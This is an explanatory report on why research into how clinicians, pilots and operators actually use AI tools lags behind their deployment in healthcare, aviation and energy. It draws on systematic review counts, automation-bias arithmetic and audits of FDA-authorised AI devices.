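# Why research on how people use AI lags behind its deployment in aviation, healthcare and energy

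## What it means to say that research lags behind deployment

A safety-critical industry is one in which a failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Examples include aviation, healthcare, energy, construction, rail and space flight. These industries are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as software that marks possible tumours on a radiologist's scan or proposes a route to a pilot. Whether such a tool makes the work safer depends partly on the software and partly on what the radiologist or pilot does with it. Researchers know much less about how people use these tools than about the software itself. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, surveyed the published research on this interaction and called it limited, fragmented and inconsistent.

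Deployment means use in real operations. A regulator's approval, a purchase or a trial does not count, since a hospital can buy a tool that nobody uses. "Research" and "lags" need more explanation, because the statement that research lags behind deployment combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

### Interaction, interface and accuracy

An AI-enabled system is any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component. Bach and colleagues take this definition from DNV, the Norwegian assurance company where most of them work. It is deliberately broad, covering both a chatbot that teaches construction workers to notice hazards and a program that classifies lesions in mammograms. It also does not specify how much authority the system has, so it includes systems that only advise as well as systems that share control of a vehicle with the driver.

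Human-AI interaction is a person's direct use of an AI system to do a task, including how they read, accept, correct or ignore its output. In a hospital, this covers the clinician who uses the system but not the patient who bears the result, so researchers could find that every clinician is satisfied without learning whether any patients were harmed.

Interaction includes how people use a tool in their work, though people often equate it with interface design, meaning the layout of screens, buttons and alerts. The Blood Utilization Calculator, one of the tools the survey covers, recommends how many units of red blood cells an adult patient needs. Clinicians were able to use it on patients outside the group it was meant for. Even with a clear display and accurate recommendations for the intended patients, the tool could mislead a doctor who applied it to someone else. A better interface might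 help, and the survey suggests that the software could detect the type of patient, but someone has to find the problem by studying clinicians at work before a designer can fix it.

How people use AI also depends on the situation. In one driving study in the survey, people relied on the automated system significantly more when there was no risk than when the risk was high or very high. A trial on a safe road would have poorly predicted how the same drivers behave on a dangerous one.

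Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, procedures and each other, and of how to design for that work. Its key term here is reliance, which means how far a user acts on a system's output. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, but later research has not always kept them separate. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so is not worth the effort. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure reliance, although the two tend to go together.

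People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so it drifted off course and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The grounding is the kind of event people have in mind when they speak of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over other evidence even when the advice is wrong. Researchers have produced the effect in experiments in several settings, but it is harder to say how strong it is in ordinary work.

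### Why an accurate AI is not enough

Standalone performance is how accurate the AI is when tested without a user. Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do the task together. The US Food and Drug Administration already recognises the difference in its guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, which lists clinical performance and standalone performance as separate assessments. A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ.

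Suppose that an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right 90% of the time. The user sees the answer and accepts or rejects it. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice ends up right, and a user who rejects right advice ends up wrong. Suppose also that the user accepts right advice 95% of the time. The pair then makes an error whenever the user accepts wrong advice or overrules right advice:

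Joint error = 0.10 × P(accept wrong advice) + 0.90 × 0.05

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the user wrongly overrules it in 45 of those 900. If the user accepts its wrong advice in 20% of the other 100 cases, 20 more errors get through, for a total of 65, or 6.5%. If the user accepts 60% of the wrong advice, the pair's error rate is 10.5%, and at 80% it is 12.5%. A test of the AI alone would show 90% accuracy in all three scenarios. A user who accepts more than 55% of the wrong advice makes the pair less accurate than the AI would be alone.

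One could argue that the solution is a better AI. The table shows AIs of different accuracy, with the user accepting 95% of correct advice in each case.

| Share of wrong advice the user accepts | Joint error, AI right 90% | Joint error, AI right 95% | Joint error, AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5% | 5.75% | 5.15% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 7.75% | 5.55% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 8.75% | 5.75% |
| No user (AI alone) | 10% | 5% | 1% |

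Better software helps, but a 95% accurate AI with a credulous user makes more errors (8.75%) than a 90% accurate one with a careful user (6.5%). When the AI is 99% accurate, almost all the remaining errors come from users who overrule good advice, and the user and AI together make more than five times as many mistakes as the AI alone. Users would presumably overrule a very accurate system less often once they got to know it, so the last column probably overstates the error rate. Only a study with users can establish how much less often they would do so.

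The model is crude in other ways too. It treats the two acceptance rates as fixed, but the cases the AI gets wrong may well be hard for the user too, which would make the user more likely to accept wrong advice. It gives a missed tumour and a false alarm equal weight, although they are not equally dangerous. In tasks with more than two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer. Standalone accuracy is still not a good measure of safety, but joint performance also takes some care to measure.

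### An older worry about automation

The concern is more than forty years old and comes from research on automation in general. Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers most AI-enabled systems as well as ordinary autopilots.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of what automation leaves to the operator in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for any of them. In practice, the operator watches the automatic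 system and takes over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual, as well as up-to-date knowledge of the plant. An operator responding to a sudden failure has no time to build up that knowledge. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

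Monitoring the computer is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge thought it a more serious difficulty that the organisation installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the operator has no way to check the computer's decisions in real time if it weighs more factors, faster, than a human can.

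In terms of the arithmetic above, Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that users will be more likely to accept wrong advice as a system gets more reliable and they get less practice working without it. Her argument is strongest for fast processes under continuous control. A pathologist who can look at a slide again before signing the report is better placed than a reactor operator. But Bainbridge was describing computers that followed rules people had written. Systems that learn from data may have no such rules for users to consult, even when there is time.

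The experiments she reviewed had mixed results, and she did not claim that automation always makes things worse. In one, performance was worse with computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall control in a busier cockpit simulator. These measurements of how people and machines performed together, from around 1980, show that the effect of automation depends on the task and on how busy the operator is. Her paper called for more investment in people, because the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most operator training.

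Fourteen years later, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its working vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that could have helped, and *abuse* means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The last term moves some of the blame away from the operator, since a pilot or nurse who relies on a system badly may be coping with a role that others created as a by-product of automating.

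False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real fault, and an alarm catches 99% of real faults but also goes off in 1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms, so about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. It is sensible for an operator to learn to ignore such an alarm, but the operator will eventually ignore a real fault as a result.

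Parasuraman and Riley also noted that most writing on automation dealt mainly with technical issues (how the automation works, its sensors and software). This was a version of the complaint that research lags behind deployment, made a quarter of a century before the current wave of AI tools.

Human factors has its own critics, who think the field too readily treats people as the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to the discipline itself. It contends that variability in human performance is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. The arithmetic partly supports this, since users working with a 90% accurate AI outperform the AI alone only because some of them depart from its advice when it is wrong.

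### Three kinds of lag

Research on use can lag in the sense that there are too few studies with real users. The low counts in published reviews suggest that this may be the case (Bach and colleagues found 24 studies that met their criteria). The remedy would be to do more of them.

Research can also lag in maturity, if it studies prototypes while other systems are already in use. Engineers describe maturity with the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels* reserves level 9 for technology proven on a successful mission. For use outside space flight, the European Commission's *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* (2017) defines level 1 as basic principles observed, level 3 as experimental proof of concept, level 4 as technology validated in the lab and level 9 as a system proven in its operational environment. Bach and colleagues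 had to assign the levels themselves because none of the papers did, and they put no system at level 9.

Early studies are useful because a prototype is cheaper to change than a product. But they show how people behave with a prototype, often in a laboratory, without the interruptions, fatigue or months of habit that come with a job. More early studies would not close this gap, so researchers also need to study the tools after they enter service.

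A system can be technically mature but not yet ready for people to use. Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024), describe a second nine-level scale, designed for use alongside the TRL scale, that measures this human readiness. A system reaches level 5 when people from outside the design team have tried a prototype in simulations of parts of the task. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the operational environment, and level 9 requires successful operation with systematic monitoring of how people and system perform together. Handley and colleagues give the example of a programme whose human readiness trails its technical readiness by five levels, and they treat this gap as a warning of increased risk. They note that such a gap can open when an organisation uses an existing technology in a new context.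 Much AI adoption fits that description. The US Department of Defense announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) that it had adopted the scale, and one of its directors called the previous lack of such a measure "a critical gap". The ratings rest on expert judgement, so the scale gives an estimate of the lag rather than an objective measurement.

Finally, research can lag by measuring the wrong things, even when there are many studies of mature systems. A safety outcome is a measured change in harm or in the events that lead to it: deaths, injuries, accidents, or losses of the required separation between aircraft. Most studies instead use a surrogate measure, such as accuracy, trust, workload or the time a task takes. Surrogates have some value, but they can mislead. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment on overreliance in which people performed worse with the designs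 they liked and trusted most and found least demanding. A developer who had asked only for opinions would have picked the wrong design. The joint error rate in the example above is also a surrogate, because an error may harm nobody if a colleague catches it in time, but it is closer to a safety outcome than trust is.

Some lag is unavoidable on any of these interpretations, because nobody can observe routine use before it begins and rare accidents take years to accumulate. The criticism is therefore fair only where researchers could have gathered evidence earlier but didn't, or where a tool has been in use for some time and nobody has studied it. The human readiness scale is useful here because eight of its nine levels come before full operational use, when researchers can already learn a great deal from simulators and from trials with the people who will do the job.

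### What has to be true

The argument is that AI-enabled systems are in use in safety-critical work and the way people use them affects safety, but research on that use is scarce, immature or aimed at the wrong questions. Industries are therefore running risks whose size they do not know. This does not imply that the tools are dangerous, and a well-designed one may be preventing harm that is also uncounted.

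Each premise can fail, and not necessarily in the same industry. The premise about deployment seems weakest for control rooms. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, reports that grid engineers have limited access to automated assistants and mostly rely on simulation and experience. Air traffic supervisors still decide on their own how to divide the airspace among controllers. Where AI is still a proposal, research on its use may be scarce without lagging behind deployment.

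The premise about use is the best supported in general, given the arithmetic and the accidents that Lee and See describe. How much use matters for a particular tool has to be measured. It should matter less where users have time to check the output and a second person reviews the result, and more where the operator has seconds to act.

Counting papers only partly tests the remaining premise, about research, because manufacturers, airlines and hospitals may test tools with their staff and never publish the results. A short list of published studies is strong evidence that outsiders know little about how people use these systems, but weaker evidence that nobody knows much.

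## What systematic reviews of the research have counted

Researchers conducting a systematic review decide in advance which databases and terms to search and which kinds of papers to keep, then screen everything the search returns. This lets others check the counts. The survey by Bach and colleagues is the most relevant here because it covers several safety-critical industries and includes only studies of people who would use the AI system themselves. Its counts are low, but it takes some care to work out what they include.

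### Twenty-four studies in twelve years

The reviewers searched four databases (IEEE Xplore, Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and Web of Science) for peer-reviewed papers in English published between January 2011 and April 2023. The search returned 640 records, including duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 144 papers to read in full. They kept the 24 that reported empirical work on how intended users interact with a specific AI-enabled system in a safety-critical industry. The oldest is from 2019, and half appeared in 2022 or 2023.

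Of the 24 studies, 17 (71%) are about healthcare, three about driving, two about construction, one about nuclear energy and one about space. None is about aviation, although the review mentions a pilot looking for the best route as an example of someone who uses AI. In the nuclear study, ten people operated a robot so that researchers could compare ways of passing control between the operator and the AI. The results have little bearing on control rooms. In the space study, 40 people controlled a swarm of small drones indoors.

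The healthcare group is also narrower than its size suggests. Five of the 17 studies tested software for pathologists, who examine tissue samples. Others tested a chatbot for people with burnout and a robot that helps patients with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines. Studies were small throughout, and half had 14 or fewer participants. The average was higher, at about 27, because one study included 129 highway workers.

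Most of the systems were far from routine use. Bach and colleagues put five at technology readiness level (TRL) 3 and 11 at TRL 4, so two thirds had not got past a proof of concept or a laboratory test. One was at TRL 5, three were at TRL 6 and four were at TRL 8, which means complete and qualified. Where a system could have fitted two levels, the reviewers chose the lower one, so these ratings may be slightly low.

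The four systems at TRL 8, however, may be less mature than they look. They are the blood calculator, a self-diagnosis chatbot, a Telegram chatbot that trained construction workers to notice hazards, and Pepper, a social robot. According to the review, all four are commercial products with uses in other settings. Pepper may well be a finished robot, but that does not show it is ready to talk older patients through an exercise session, its task in the study.

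Sixteen of the 24 studies used only subjective measures (questionnaires, interviews and observation). Seven combined these with objective measures such as task time or heart rate, and one used only an objective measure (eye movement). The count of 16 should arguably be 15, because one of those studies also recorded radiologists' sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions they caught) and specificity (the share of harmless ones they cleared), which most people would call objective.

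The review's table of measures contains no injuries, deaths or patient outcomes. The closest measure to a safety outcome is probably the number of times the robot in the nuclear study hit something.

The studies are too few and too varied to combine into an overall result. For example, two of the pathology tools had opposite effects on speed. Six pathologists worked 35% more efficiently with one, while 12 clinicians took 1 minute 17 seconds longer with the other because they had to interpret and check its output.

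The review sorts the influences on the interaction into seven factors, none of which is how long or how often people had used the system. The reviewers think this is because researchers usually look at a single session. A single session cannot show whether skill fades over years of monitoring, as Bainbridge worried it would.

Three of the four authors work for DNV, which was developing a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems when they wrote the review. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such systems need more scrutiny. This is a reason to be cautious about how the review interprets its counts, but not to discount the counts themselves, because the team registered its protocol in advance and published its search strings and a table of every study.

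### A different search gives different proportions

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give a newer and larger count of research on human-AI teaming, in which people and AI systems work together towards a shared goal. For *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, they searched five databases for experiments with human participants published between January 2015 and August 2025, and kept 104 of 1,084 records. The field has grown quickly, with 85 of the 104 studies dating from 2022 or later.

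| Setting | Bach and colleagues: 24 studies, to April 2023 | Kargarnovin and colleagues: 104 studies, to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 71% | 9% |
| Aviation | none | 12%, together with military and defence |
| Energy | 4% (one study) | no category |
| Driving and other transport | 13% | 3% |
| Construction | 8% | no category |
| Space | 4% | 2% |
| Emergency response and public safety | none | 11% |
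| Gaming and entertainment | outside the scope | 19% |
| No particular industry | outside the scope | 22% |

Healthcare's share is 71% in one review and 9% in the other, mainly because the two teams selected papers differently. The first team included only safety-critical industries. The second accepted any setting but searched for the phrases "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", which a radiologist testing a detection program may never use. Neither percentage is an estimate of healthcare's share of research as a whole.

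In *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026) mapped ten reviews of cognitive bias in human-AI interaction, six of which dealt with healthcare. They warned that this concentration describes the papers they retrieved, not the wider field. They had not searched the ACM or IEEE databases, which hold much of the computing literature.

The 12% for aviation, military and defence comes to 12 studies, and the review's full list gives aviation as the sole setting for only four of them. Two more are listed under a joint aviation and military heading. At least one of the four concerns remotely piloted aircraft, so at most three of them are about pilots in a cockpit. Two of the four appeared in 2020 and 2021, within the period that Bach and colleagues searched. The zero in their table therefore means only that no study of people working with AI in aviation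 both turned up in their search and met their criteria, not that no such study existed.

Kargarnovin and colleagues also assigned each study one main topic. They assigned 24 studies to joint performance, 15 to trust, 13 to explainability and transparency, 11 to decision-making, 10 each to team processes and perception, 8 each to communication and autonomy, and 5 to ethics.

Some of these performance studies suggest that an accurate AI is not enough to make a team perform well. In one experiment, an update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because users had learned when to expect errors from the old version and the new one behaved differently. Another study found cases in which teams with an AI member did worse than all-human teams.

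Safety is not one of the nine topics. The reviewers' coding guide lists "safety or harm outcomes" only among the signs that a study belongs under ethics, the smallest group. The other 99 studies may still have covered safety, since the guide puts errors and mission success under performance, and some of those errors may have been dangerous. But readers cannot tell from the review how many researchers measured harm. The reviewers also did not grade the quality of individual studies, so a careful simulator experiment counts the same as a weak one.

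### Tests that leave out the user

Another way to look for a gap is to count the studies that test an AI system but not how people use it. Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025) provide the clearest count in *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies of AI-Enhanced Situational Awareness*. They searched for studies of AI systems that help soldiers, police officers and border guards understand what is happening around them. They found 724 journal articles and discarded 589 as off the subject. They dropped 95 of the remaining 135 because the researchers had tested the AI model without assessing how people interacted with it. After further exclusions, 39 were left.

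The review counted more than two articles about the model alone for each one that also considered the user. This ratio is more informative than most in this literature because the 135 articles had already passed a check for relevance. However, it applies to a neighbouring field. The reviewers excluded transport and process control, which rules out most work on cockpits and power plants, and they searched only for open-access journal articles.

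Asan and Choudhury (2021), in *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, searched 24 journals and nine conference proceedings from 2010 to 2020 and found 48 studies of AI in healthcare. Most of the journals and proceedings were in human factors, the field that studies how people use equipment, yet 18 of the studies were mainly about developing an algorithm. Only five compared the AI with clinicians, and five compared it with a clinical or other baseline standard.

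The 48 studies also include some in which nobody used an AI tool to treat a patient. Researchers applied machine learning to posts on mental health forums, for example, or used a neural network to look for the causes of burnout among nurses. Fifteen of the studies had no human participants. The count of 48 therefore overstates the amount of research on clinicians using AI.

That review ends in 2020. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* (Kushniruk and Kaufman, 2025) covers work from 2022 and 2023 and reports a rapid increase in human factors articles on healthcare AI. It also reports that researchers were moving from the laboratory to tests in real settings. Kushniruk and Kaufman selected articles by theme, so they could not measure either trend.

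The older complaint persists, though. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, reviewed 52 publications on AI that advises clinicians and concluded that most research still judges these systems by accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, while trust, reliance and automation bias remain underexplored. They chose the publications to help them build a new evaluation framework, which gave them a reason to look for gaps, and readers cannot tell from their selection how common the neglect is.

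Karraz and Shahin's most useful contribution may be an example of what accuracy tests miss. Suppose an AI detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it marks a suspicious spot, the hospital can require the radiologist to record an independent opinion before seeing the AI's finding. When it marks nothing, there is no finding to question, and the radiologist may be reassured and look less carefully. If the patient has one of the 5% of nodules that the AI misses, the hospital's records will show an ordinary oversight, with no sign that the AI played a part. Karraz and Shahin call this "AI omission trust". It is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown how often it happens or whether it is separate from automation bias.

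Even researchers who measure reliance on AI often do so under conditions unlike real work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that most studies recruited novices and many used a simulated AI instead of a working one. These studies add to the number of papers on human-AI interaction, but few of them can show how a trained professional behaves with a particular product.

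### From a low count to a gap

Bach and colleagues kept 24 of 640 records (3.75%) and regard this low percentage as a sign of a research gap. It is weak evidence of one, because the percentage also depends on how broad the search was. Their search combined seven groups of words, and several were so general that they match almost any empirical paper, such as "improve", "result" and "method". The team deliberately searched broadly because narrower phrases had missed relevant work in pilot searches, but a broad search also returns many irrelevant papers. If a more precise search had returned 320 records containing the same 24 studies, the rate would have doubled to 7.5%.

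The other reviews show the same problem. Kargarnovin and colleagues kept 9.6% of their records on teaming, and Salmela and colleagues kept 5.4% of theirs on security, but this does not mean that teaming is nearly twice as well researched. Bach and colleagues rejected 120 papers after reading them in full, some because they did not involve users and others because they had no concrete AI system or came from an industry that was not safety-critical, so the 120 cannot all be counted as studies that ignored the user.

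The number 24 is more meaningful than the percentage, but it is best read as a minimum. The search returned only papers containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and also "safety", "safe" or "trust". It did not include the terms "automation", "machine learning" or "decision support", so it could easily miss a study of pilots and cockpit automation.

The survey could also miss a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. Such a study measures how well radiologists and software perform together, which the survey was meant to find evidence about, but the paper may refer only to "deep learning" and diagnostic accuracy and never mention trust.

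The reviews by Asan and Choudhury and by Bach and colleagues both covered healthcare studies published between 2011 and 2020, but they have no study in common. The older review includes a field study of an eye-screening system with 13 clinicians and 50 patients, and a study in which 12 pathologists used an AI tool to find similar images. Both studies appear to meet the later review's criteria. The less two searches overlap, the more papers both are likely to have missed. These two used different sources and criteria, so we can't estimate the total number of studies from their lack of overlap, but it is probably well above 24.

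Large search totals do not prove that research is plentiful, either. Kushniruk and Kaufman got 65,710 results for "human factors" in the two years they covered, and 1,605 when they added "health informatics". These are unscreened hits, and many will have nothing to do with AI.

Bach and colleagues probably also undercounted the research, because they left out company and government reports, where a manufacturer's user tests would appear if released, and ended their search in April 2023, before much of the recent growth. Even a complete count of studies could not by itself establish a lag. Seventeen healthcare studies would be plenty for three products in use but very few for several hundred, so establishing a lag also requires knowing how many tools are in use and what their developers claim for them.

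These counts therefore suggest that research on how people use AI in safety-critical work is hard to find, but they don't establish that little exists. A hospital manager or safety engineer who searches with everyday words will find a few scattered papers, and may reasonably conclude that nobody knows how a tool performs with its users. The counts are even less conclusive for particular industries. One energy study and no aviation studies are too few to compare, and specialists in both fields may have published relevant work using other terms. Finding out whether they have requires a search in each industry's own vocabulary.

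The evidence on maturity is stronger, though not conclusive. Sixteen of the 24 systems were at TRL 3 or 4, and it would take many missing studies of working products to reverse that majority. Such studies may exist, since a hospital checking a product it has already bought might call the work an audit and name the product without mentioning AI. Bach and colleagues also point out that research papers naturally tend to deal with prototypes.

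There is better evidence that researchers tend to test the model without the user. This tendency appears in the count by Salmela and colleagues, where irrelevant papers do not distort the ratio, and in human factors publications, where one would least expect it.

A better search could change some of these findings much more than others. If the search by Bach and colleagues had missed 24 reader studies, all of which recorded diagnostic accuracy, adding them would cut the share of studies with only subjective measures from 67% to 33%. The lack of data on harm would remain, because a reader study does not follow the patient after the radiologist gives an answer.

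## Healthcare: many authorised tools, few tested with clinicians

Healthcare is the easiest industry in which to compare deployment with research, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. Each entry links to the device's public record. Researchers can therefore start from the products and look for evidence on each one, rather than rely on search terms to find the relevant papers.

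### What the list counts

The list of FDA-authorised AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, which covers decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total, with 1,230 entries (76%) in radiology, followed by 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. The FDA authorised 80 of these devices in 2019, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025.

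The number of distinct tools that advise clinicians is much smaller than the number of entries in FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A new version of a product can get its own entry, so the brain-scan program GBrain MRI appears once for April 2025 and again for August. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined software that helps clinicians interpret medical images and found 140 clearances for 104 products. The list also includes MRI scanners and ultrasound machines that contain some AI, alongside programs that show a radiologist where a tumour might be.

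The FDA's list also leaves out some AI devices. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive.

An entry on the FDA's list shows that a company may sell the device, not that anyone uses it. Surveys of hospitals are better evidence of use. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that provided the hospital's electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data. Deployment is widespread, but the survey mostly describes risk scores built into record systems, and many of those are not on the list.

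### Tools that are not on the list

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software for hospital administration and patient records. An AI assistant that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation can fall under these exclusions. A wrong dose in a draft note can still reach the patient if the doctor signs it without reading it carefully.

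The Act also excludes some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. One condition is that the health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The law thus treats the clinician as a safeguard, but the exemption means that the manufacturer doesn't have to show the FDA whether clinicians actually review the basis on a busy ward, after months of mostly correct advice. Bainbridge's objection to asking a person to check a computer applies here too.

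The authorised tools also don't include chatbots. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to Mesko, but clinicians can use general-purpose chatbots that nobody has submitted as medical devices. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

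### What a manufacturer has to show

Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96%) reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA considers performance tests in the comparison, but the manufacturer does not have to run a new clinical trial if it can show equivalence without one.

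Two other routes have stricter requirements. A device of low or moderate risk with no predicate can go through a De Novo request, as 40 of the listed devices did. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, and only 21 of the listed devices took that route.

The 510(k) pathway suits a new surgical clamp that differs from the old one in its handle better than it suits software that gives advice. Suppose a company tests a tumour detector with radiologists and gets it authorised. A second company shows that its own detector is equally accurate on stored scans and names the first as its predicate, and a third company then names the second. The third detector may display a score out of 100 where the first drew a box around the suspicious spot. Radiologists may respond quite differently to the two displays, but comparing the detectors'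 accuracy will not reveal this. McNamara and colleagues warn that even minor differences in output may have large effects on clinical results.

The chain of predicates can also start with a device that has no AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traced a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) back to such devices. A recall does not necessarily break the chain either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rules allow a manufacturer to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

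In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA does expect tests with users when someone could cause serious harm by using a device wrongly. The manufacturer watches at least 15 people from each group of intended users carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions. This shows whether a nurse can set up an infusion pump without a dangerous mistake. It is less informative about whether a radiologist who operates detection software correctly will believe a wrong answer. To find that out, the manufacturer needs a reader study, which the FDA's guidance on such software covers under clinical performance.

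For the most common kind of image-reading tool, however, the core study the FDA requires for clearance tests the software alone. McNamara and colleagues found that 59% of the 104 products were triage tools, which flag urgent scans so that a clinician looks at them sooner. The reasoning is that these tools, which do not mark the image or offer a diagnosis, only change the order in which clinicians read the scans, and that clinicians will read every scan anyway.

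This holds only if clinicians treat an unflagged scan as unread. The FDA evidently doubted that they all did, because it wrote to remind healthcare providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage. A standalone test would also miss some benefits. McNamara and colleagues cite a randomised trial of such software that measured how soon stroke patients received treatment, which depends on the whole team responding to the alert.

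Manufacturers can also make some changes to their products without a new submission if the FDA has authorised a plan that describes the changes and how the manufacturer will check them. IntuitionLabs reports that about 10% of AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. This is a reasonable way to let software improve, but in the teaming experiment described above, a more accurate update could make the team perform worse, and checking only accuracy would not reveal this.

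In September 2026 the FDA declined to loosen the system further for radiology. The Australian company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt four types of radiology AI from some 510(k) submissions if the manufacturer already had clearance for a related device. In return, companies would monitor their products after sale and offer training plans. The agency replied that nobody had shown the premarket submissions to be unnecessary, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

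### What the audits found

Several teams have reviewed the evidence for the devices on the list. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, come closest to examining how people use them. They read the summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised between 1995 and June 2024 and found that the manufacturer had tested 56 of them (8%) with a human in the loop. Another measure was prospective testing, which researchers plan before collecting the data, and 33 devices (5%) had it. Some form of clinical testing had been done for 208 (29%). Only six devices had all three kinds of testing.

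In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for registered trials, and linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to at least one. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of these cases, and a process measure such as efficiency in three. The remaining three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the trials were small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer, and industry sponsored 32.

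| Audit | Devices | Where the team looked | Tests reported | Devices with patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | FDA summaries, papers, adverse event and recall databases | 53 with prospective data, 6 randomised trials | 3 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | FDA summaries | 56 with a human in the loop, 33 prospective | not counted |
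| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | FDA website and summaries | 41 prospective without randomisation, 12 randomised | not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Trial registrations linked in FDA summaries, PubMed | 34 with registered trials | 3 |

The four teams agree that prospective testing is uncommon, but they largely read about the same devices in the same documents, so their findings are not independent. They also disagree about what counts as a clinical test. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices (56%), while Sivakumar and colleagues report 29% for radiology. A lower rate of studies in radiology cannot explain the difference, because even if all 211 devices from other specialties had a study, 294 of the 692 radiology devices (42%) would have one too.

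The broader definition provides little information about users. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, and a manufacturer can do a retrospective study by running its software on stored scans with no clinician present. The summaries for another 259 did not include the study design.

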